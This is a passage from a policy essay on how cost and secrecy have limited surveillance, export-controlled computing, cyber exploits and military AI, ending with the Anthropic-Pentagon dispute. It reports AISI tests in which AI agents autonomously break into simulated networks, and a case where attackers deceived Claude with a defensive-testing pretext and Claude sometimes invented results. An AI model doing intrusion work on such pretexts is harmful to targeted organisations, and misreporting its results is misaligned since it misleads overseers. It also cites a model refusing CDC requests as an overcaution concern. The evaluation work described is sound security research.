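Buyers also got round the controls. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without the proper licences and, after two years of negotiations, moved them to a commercial centre in the same town. A Chinese military institute acquired an American computer through a dealer in Hong Kong, and the United States later recovered it. China allowed no inspections of delivered computers until 1998, and in early 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks. A congressional committee reported that Chinese users were linking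 lower-powered computers into clusters. Clustering was probably a more serious problem than smuggling, because each computer in a cluster could be legal to export.

It is hard to say how much military work the controls prevented. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its computers were far behind Western ones, which McLoughlin and Fergusson count as a success for the Western allies' joint embargo. But central planning probably explains much of the gap. Weapons programmes also depended on more than computing power. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests, which few countries have. Faster computers were most useful to established nuclear powers, which could use them to improve their warheads with fewer tests. Other countries still lacked test data after computers became easy to obtain.

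### What it cost to follow someone

Unlike in the other cases, the original owners, the police, did more surveillance when the price fell. A police force used to need several officers at a time to follow a suspect secretly for weeks. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the hourly cost to American police of tracking one person by different methods.

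| Method | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Five officers in five cars | $275 |
| Five officers on foot | $250 |
| Radio beeper on a car, with officers following the signal | a little over $100 |
| GPS device on a car, for one day | $10 |
| GPS device on a car, for 28 days | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the company Sprint, for 28 days | $0.04 |

Most of the cost of police tracking used to be wages, so it rose with every hour. A GPS device has a single upfront cost, so the cost per hour falls the longer police leave it running. Month-long tracking, once the most expensive kind, came to have the lowest cost per hour.

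Bankston and Soltani wrote in response to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices ruled against the government. The majority opinion relied on officers having physically attached the device, but five justices thought that tracking somebody for so long could itself invade privacy. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical rather than legal, because long surveillance was so expensive that police rarely attempted it.

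Bankston and Soltani turned this into a rule of thumb. If a new method of tracking is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces, it upsets people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and the Constitution should restrict it. The radio beeper, which the Supreme Court allowed police to use in 1983, passes because it only halved the cost of following someone by car. Tracking someone by GPS for 28 days fails because it costs about a three-hundredth as much as using a beeper. The rule could miss a series of smaller price cuts that add up to a tenfold drop.

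After the *Jones* decision, the general counsel of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said that the bureau had switched off about 3,000 GPS trackers. Following 3,000 people around the clock, with five cars for each person, would have cost more than $7 billion a year, close to the FBI's whole budget at the time. The bureau would never have followed most of those people in person. Some of the trackers may have had a judge's approval, so they weren't necessarily all evidence of abuse, but they suggest that cost had limited police surveillance more than officers' own judgement had.

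Judges have since replaced part of the old limit. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company, and noted that such records cost practically nothing to get. But several federal agencies bought location data that commercial brokers had collected from phone apps, and argued that they needed no warrant for information sold openly. High prices had limited every agency, whatever its purpose, but a court ruling covers only the methods that come before the court.

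Message surveillance followed a similar path much earlier. Diffie and Hellman pointed out in the 1970s that listening to telephone calls required costly human listeners, whereas a computer could read telegrams and telex messages by itself. The NSA had reportedly scanned all telegraph and telex traffic entering and leaving the United States for keywords. Software can now transcribe speech too, so the number of human listeners no longer limits how many calls an agency can monitor.

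### A tool that escaped

The NSA also looked for flaws in common software and wrote programs, called exploits, that used them to break into computers. One of these, EternalBlue, worked against Microsoft Windows. *The Washington Post* reported that the agency used it for more than five years and considered it extremely valuable for gathering intelligence. During that time the NSA did not tell Microsoft about the flaw, because Microsoft would have fixed it.

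A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit, along with other NSA tools, and published it on 14 April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who they were. The NSA had apparently learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

WannaCry struck on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. The program spread by itself from one computer to the next, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to stop it. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers collected a small sum in ransoms, far less than the cost of the damage.

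NotPetya followed on 27 June. It spread from companies in Ukraine to others around the world, destroying data behind a fake ransom demand. The shipping company Maersk lost as much as $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost more than twice that. A former White House official put the total damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to the Russian military, which Russia denied. The leaked exploit accounts for only part of the damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to spread to computers that had Microsoft's fix.

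The NSA's restraint was limited. It broke into other people's computers and left the public exposed to a flaw it knew about, but as far as anyone has reported, it didn't use the exploit to shut down hospitals or wipe shipping companies' records. The new users did both within three months. This is the clearest of the four cases in which newcomers held back less than the original owner. If the attributions are right, two other governments, not amateurs, did the worst damage, so state ownership didn't guarantee careful use.

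Price had little to do with this case. North Korea and Russia could both afford skilled programmers before 2017, but they lacked this particular secret until the leak let them use it for free. Such tools may also spread without a leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese-linked group had been using a version of some of the same NSA tools in 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed, which would mean that the NSA exposed the tools by using them.

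### How long each limit lasted

| What limited use | How long it lasted | What ended it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching for DES keys | About 20 years | Cheaper chips | Longer keys |
| Any one export threshold for computers | From a few months to about four years | Faster ordinary machines and clusters | A higher threshold |
| Cost of following a suspect | Until GPS and mobile phones became common | Tracking without officers | Warrants for some methods |
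| Secrecy of the NSA's exploit | Reportedly more than five years | A leak | Software updates, where people installed them |

People had more warning before the limits that depended on price failed than before the one that depended on secrecy did. Five years passed between Wiener's design and EFF's machine, and critics had predicted the problem two decades earlier. That was enough time to develop a replacement for DES, although the government used the time poorly. After the NSA's exploit leaked, people who hadn't updated Windows had 28 days to do so.

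What replaced each limit depended mainly on whether a cheap defence existed. Encryption had an excellent one, and Windows users had a good one that many of them neglected. People who carry phones have almost no technical defence against location tracking, so their remaining protection comes from judges and legislators. Nobody found a defence against other countries' supercomputers, and the United States settled for controlling only the fastest ones.

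The public did not rely for long on the owners' own restraint in any of the four cases. The police reduced their tracking when a court required it, and the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the exploit. The United States had thousands of atomic bombs and didn't use them, but that still looks like an exception. One reason may be that breaking a code or tracking a car, unlike using a bomb, is routine work that nobody outside the agency is likely to notice.

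AI shares features with several of these cases. Chips get cheaper gradually, as they did for DES, while a model's parameters are a file that somebody could steal and publish overnight, like the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. Unlike EternalBlue, which ran on ordinary computers, a large AI model still needs expensive chips to run. A stolen model would therefore be most useful at first to those who already had the hardware, and would reach everyone else as the cost of running it fell.

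## Which military uses of AI need scarce computing power?

Much military AI is far smaller than a large language model and doesn't need expensive chips. A high price for computing power can restrain only the uses that need a lot of it, and these may not be the ones that do the most damage in war.

| Use | To run it | To build the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on board a drone | One small computer, about $250 to $2,000 | Very little computing power, but good battlefield images |
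| Systems that propose targets | No public chip count; the work can run in rented data centres | Little for recognising images, unknown for the rest |
| Frontier language models for planning and intelligence | A few dozen advanced chips per copy, or a contract with a supplier | A cluster costing billions |
| AI agents in cyber operations | Tens to hundreds of dollars per attempt | A cluster costing billions |

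### Small models on drones

Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. To get around this, the pilot can mark the target while the picture is still clear. A small model on board then finds the target in each new frame and steers towards it. This takes little computing power because the model only has to recognise a few kinds of object.

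*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. The Ukrainian models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots. The paper puts the Orin at about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. That ratio fits the most powerful Orin, which sold for about $2,000 in 2025, while the cheapest sold for about $250.

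A basic attack drone of the kind Ukrainian pilots fly through video goggles costs roughly $500. Adding a $250 computer raises the price by half but can reduce the cost of each hit. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, gave success rates of 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. At the midpoint of each range, a hit costs about $3,300 without the computer and $1,000 with it. Much of her evidence came from people who make or buy these systems, so the real saving may be smaller.

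Some cheap weapons hardly need AI. Iran's Shahed drone, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in the thousands, can fly to coordinates entered before launch. The United States developed a similar drone, called LUCAS, that costs about $35,000. US Central Command said that American forces first used it in combat in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. No limit on AI chips would have kept Iran or the United States from having such a weapon.

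### Systems that propose targets

According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google left, began in 2017 with convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition model much older than today's large language models. The software company Palantir later took over the project, and its Maven Smart System now combines many sources of intelligence for American and NATO commanders. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the system in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had required some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

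Israel's best-known systems are the Gospel, which reportedly proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, says such tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, which owns the systems. He was describing an 11-day conflict in 2021, so it doesn't show that the military could keep up this rate in a long war.

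Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. Sullivan considers the systems' accuracy unknown because secrecy keeps outsiders from checking it.

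Nobody has published a chip count for either system. In 2025 the Associated Press reported, from internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was almost 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing over 13.6 million gigabytes of data on Microsoft's servers. These figures show that an army could rent far more computing power in the middle of a war without first building a data centre, though they don't show that the services selected targets.

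Analysts' time had limited the number of targets, much as officers' wages once limited how many suspects the police could follow. Sullivan points out that the law of war doesn't replace this limit. Commanders must judge separately for each attack whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so a longer list of lawful targets can mean many more civilian deaths without any single attack breaking the rule.

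### Language models in planning and intelligence

Armed forces can buy access to a frontier language model instead of training one. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic worth up to $200 million each. The chips in xAI's Colossus machine alone had cost 35 times the $200 million maximum. Sullivan sees the Pentagon's willingness to pay four competing suppliers as a sign that it can absorb losses that would deter a business.

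Press reports say that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude in launching its operations against Iran, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk in a dispute over limits on military use. The reports are not enough to establish how much difference Claude made. A model that summarises intelligence might change a commander's decision, or it might only save an analyst a few hours.

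Military budgets for AI are also small beside those of the large technology companies. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that the world's armed forces spent $9.2 billion on AI in 2023 and would spend $38.8 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is about a sixth of the capital spending of the five largest American owners of computing power in a single quarter of 2026. The categories don't match exactly, but armed forces could afford to rent much more computing power than they do.

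The Belfer Center notes that smaller states can also license a model they could not afford to train. But they then depend on the supplier and its government. In June 2026 the United States required licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

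### A simulated network attack

Cyber operations offer the best public evidence on what an attacker gains from computing power, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published both success rates and costs. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI agents can break into them. These agents are models that can run commands and use the results to choose their next step without a person's help.

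In the cyber range called The Last Ones, an AI agent starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in April 2026. The range was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending it and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

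The institute then built Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing secret commercial research. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no route deliberately left open. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done so.

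| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
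| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every run it finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for the later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. Woodward and Rogoyski relay the Kimi K3 result from a joint British and American assessment.

In the Zero Energy tests, AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions of the models, so the results show what the models can do without those safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range also had no human defenders. A real company might notice an intruder that spends hours exploring its network. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because the models did a kind of original security research it hadn't seen before and may be capable of more.

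### What more computing power buys

AISI measures the computing power used in an attempt in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Suppliers charge by the token, so a limit on tokens also limits spending. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

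Some attacks need a minimum amount of computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, the best models could reliably complete work that takes an expert about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. A slightly older model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, so the newer models gained more from the same increase.

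Testing a model with a low computing budget can make it look safer than it is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend testing across a wide range of budgets to show what both rich and poorer attackers could achieve.

Both the shorter tasks and the longer runs cost little. On the shorter tasks, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A full run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, gave a nearly identical figure of about £65, which may well come from the same tests. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight Chinese models.

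A model that is cheap to run may still fail often. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into The Last Ones as an Anthropic model seven months older. A better measure than cost per attempt is cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. A model that costs $85 a run and succeeds once in ten tries costs $850 per success. A tight spending limit can raise this figure by cutting off runs that were about to succeed.

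GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its cost per success was the cost of a run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives a median of $168 and about 15 hours per run, and a fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes that cost about $50. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at $429 per solution.

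### Would that price stop a state or a criminal group?

The cost would not stop a state. At $168 each, 10,000 attacks on networks like Zero Energy would cost less than $1.7 million. Harder operations would cost more, but probably not enough to stop a state either. AISI finds that tasks that take a person an hour need millions of tokens, while a week's work needs billions. At the price of the Opus runs, a billion tokens cost about $850, so a task that would take an expert weeks might cost several thousand dollars, if a model could do it at all.

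A criminal group could afford this too, since one modest ransom would pay for hundreds of attempts. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that earlier estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million, so there is no standard price for comparison. His survey of attackers suggests that money was often not the main obstacle. Terrorist groups, for example, have sometimes been fairly well funded but usually lacked technical ability. An agent that supplies that ability for a few hundred dollars removes that obstacle.

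In a more reassuring 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term, because only they had the money, training data and expertise. It expected other groups mostly to adapt commercial and open models. But after the Zero Energy results, the agency advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which presumably includes this assessment.

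For now, access is a bigger obstacle than price. The company that runs a closed model can refuse a request, watch for suspicious activity and ban the user. An attacker can avoid this supervision by running an open-weight model privately, but these models have recently trailed closed ones by several months on AISI's tests. The attacker also has to find the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about ten H200 chips even if each parameter took up only half a byte. A criminal group could rent that many chips for less than $100 an hour.

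Attackers can also use a closed model by deceiving it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected attacks on about 30 organisations, and attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had told Claude that it was testing defences, and it did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the attacks observed so far have mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

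Scarce chips would limit the total number of attacks more than they would hinder any single attack. An attacker would need a great many chips to search every company network in a country at once, but not to attack a few chosen targets. The Jakarta Post reports AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, which some attackers would probably choose even if they could attack only a few targets.

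### Do rules about computing power miss the weapons that matter?

Gupta and Reddie use "LLM Mirage" (LLM stands for large language model) for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to build it. They argue that American officials adopted this belief because chips are easy to count and license, while nobody had agreed on what makes an AI system a weapon. The October 2023 reporting order, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

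Training a drone's targeting model takes far less computing than any such threshold. If learning from one picture takes about 100 billion operations, then 300 passes through 100,000 pictures take 3 × 10^18 operations, around one thirty-millionth of the limit. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. The hard part of such a project is getting suitable pictures, which export rules for chips don't restrict.

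Gupta and Reddie argue that a weapon costing thousands of dollars that can reliably destroy one costing millions may change a war more than a huge model that writes reports. The United States has particular reason to worry because it relies heavily on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other expensive equipment. They want the government to test what AI systems can do in realistic conditions and set hardware limits based on the results.

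The best reply is that cyber operations are different. Only the newest frontier models solved Zero Energy, and on AISI's other tests the same model did better with a larger budget. Gupta and Reddie themselves count finding unknown software flaws and writing programs to exploit them as weaponisation. For these capabilities, the computing power behind a model is a useful warning sign, at least until cheaper models catch up. Gupta and Reddie also cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as proof that developers can get round limits on chips, but its makers used thousands of advanced data-centre chips that the rules at the time had allowed. This shows that the rules had a gap, but it doesn't show that computing power was unimportant.

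Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power matters, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which dangers deserve the most attention. Controls on large clusters might delay a rival's best hacking agent, but they would have done little to limit the use of drones in Ukraine.

### Do leaders use cheap weapons more readily?

A weapon's price does not determine how many of its own people a country risks by using it. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost well over $100 million. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The money mattered much less to him than the fact that no American had died.

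Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this reaction in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played through simulated crises that were identical except that the other side shot down a drone in some and a crewed aircraft in others. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. A survey experiment and historical cases supported the same conclusion. Players don't face voters or grieving families, so the wargames may understate how strongly a government would react to a pilot's death.

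Lin-Greenberg's result concerns what happens after a shootdown. Leaders may still find it easier to send a drone, and he notes that earlier scholarship had mostly expected drones to make them more willing to start using force. Drones could therefore lead to more frequent clashes, each less likely to escalate.

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American service members who direct air strikes from the ground for *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019). These respondents generally preferred aircraft with a pilot on board over drones, particularly when friendly troops were in danger, because they trusted an onboard pilot more to support them. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017), Macdonald and Schneider connect the use of unmanned weapons to the president's own attitude to risk, so some leaders may be more tempted than others to use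 the same drone.

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) that force requiring little money and risking few lives can make threats more believable. In a long conflict, an enemy may expect a democracy to tire of its losses and leave, but a country with drones can keep fighting. A believable threat might make fighting unnecessary. Zegart's argument differs from the usual theory, which holds that a government shows resolve by accepting a sacrifice, such as sending troops who might die.

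In the earlier example of Fearon's model, A would accept anything above 0.50 of the territory, and B would concede up to 0.75. If drones cut A's cost of fighting from 0.10 to 0.02, A would insist on at least 0.58. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but the range of deals both sides would accept would be narrower and likely to favour A more.

In 2016, Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued that the effect of armed drones depended on the target. The drones of the time would change little between states with good air defences, because they were slow and easy to shoot down, but they could make force more tempting against militants or a government's domestic opponents. In *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), Horowitz argues that accurate weapons have since become cheap enough for even poorer states and armed groups to use in large numbers. Large numbers can make up for the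 weakness of each drone. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, over a hundred times as much as a LUCAS drone, so a defender can run short of interceptors long before the attacker runs short of drones.

None of these experiments varied the price of a weapon while keeping the risk to its users the same, so the evidence on price is mostly indirect. A low price seems to affect how freely armies attack during a war. A $500 drone is worth using against a single soldier, but a $200,000 guided missile rarely is. Yet a high price can also lead to less careful attacks. Officers told *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military preferred unguided bombs for junior militants marked by Lavender, because it didn't want to use up expensive precision bombs on unimportant people. If they were right, the military saved money by putting neighbours in more danger.

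Sullivan thinks military AI in general shifts losses onto other people. Taxpayers pay for systems that fail, and civilians suffer from attacks on the wrong targets. The Test in Ukraine programme lets foreign companies try out weapons in combat and get rapid feedback from Ukrainian experts, while nearby soldiers and civilians bear the risk of failure.

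## Can a company that owns the computers and models limit military use?

An army needs nobody's permission to fly a drone that steers itself with a $250 computer, but when it rents data centres or frontier models, it depends on companies that can refuse. But after Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took over the analysis of drone footage. Several companies have since refused or restricted a military or intelligence use, and in some of these cases the customer found another supplier.

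### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had reportedly intercepted the calls in bulk in Gaza and the West Bank and used AI tools to analyse them. The archive held thousands of terabytes of data, some of it in data centres in the Netherlands. Israeli officials denied using Microsoft's services in this way.

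Microsoft opened a review. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) reports that the review found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s account. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity.

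The surveillance probably didn't stop. According to *The Guardian*'s sources, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so no independent source has confirmed where the recordings went. EFF had asked Amazon and Google about their work for Israel, and neither gave a substantive answer. Storage is a standard product that several companies sell, so Microsoft's refusal was fairly easy to get around.

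Microsoft also had trouble finding out what its customer was doing. Smith said the company had relied on business records and internal messages and had not looked at the customer's content. EFF points out that an earlier review by the same law firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. The company acted only after journalists reported what the unit was storing.

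### Anthropic keeps two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. The Pentagon could use Claude for some things ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. It could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

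In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

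Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

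Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to Nishtha Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026).

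### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company lacks the authority to decide what the armed forces may do. Congress and the courts decide that, and voters can remove the president who commands the forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to follow several sets of private rules on top of the law, and might end up arguing with a company during a war about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

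The Pentagon also feared that a supplier with objections might fail it at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable a model during an operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Government lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic helped fix that problem, but a similar refusal during an attack could lead to deaths.

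Anthropic replied that it knew how its own model failed. Amodei argued from the company's tests that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This seems right, so a promise to obey the law gives little protection against them. Federal agencies have already bought location data without a warrant, and a model that could combine it for the whole population would make those purchases far more revealing.

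Amodei also denied wanting a say in operations. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him saying the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

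Anthropic has the stronger technical argument about models it has already delivered. The district court found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and the government largely abandoned its claim about a backdoor. The Pentagon's concern is more reasonable for future models, because Anthropic's training influences what each new version will refuse to do.

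The argument about authority is harder to settle. It gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't show that a company must sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Better models could remove Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen its other objection, to mass surveillance, by making surveillance more effective.

### Two courts reach different answers

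The Pentagon had applied the supply-chain label under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this description. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

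Lin thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal.

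The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in this case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even with good motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

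The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of the majority, which concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected the contract term, not because of its criticism. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and during that time the Pentagon had given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when the company rejected the term.

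As a result, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

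### Did the Pentagon find another supplier?

By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, Michael said. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks. Michael said the disruption was minimal, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Gupta lists seven companies that had agreed by early May to supply AI for those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. Under Hegseth's January order, their contracts presumably allow any lawful use.

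Google's presence on the list suggests that a company's own restraint may not last. In 2018, after the protests over Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Some Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but by then both companies were supplying the Pentagon.

Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has used any of the replacement models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, or ever intended to. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of such work, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting broader permission elsewhere.

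Switching took time, and the military reportedly relied on Claude in Iran after the label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". They gave this more weight than the financial risk to one company, which they saw as fairly limited.

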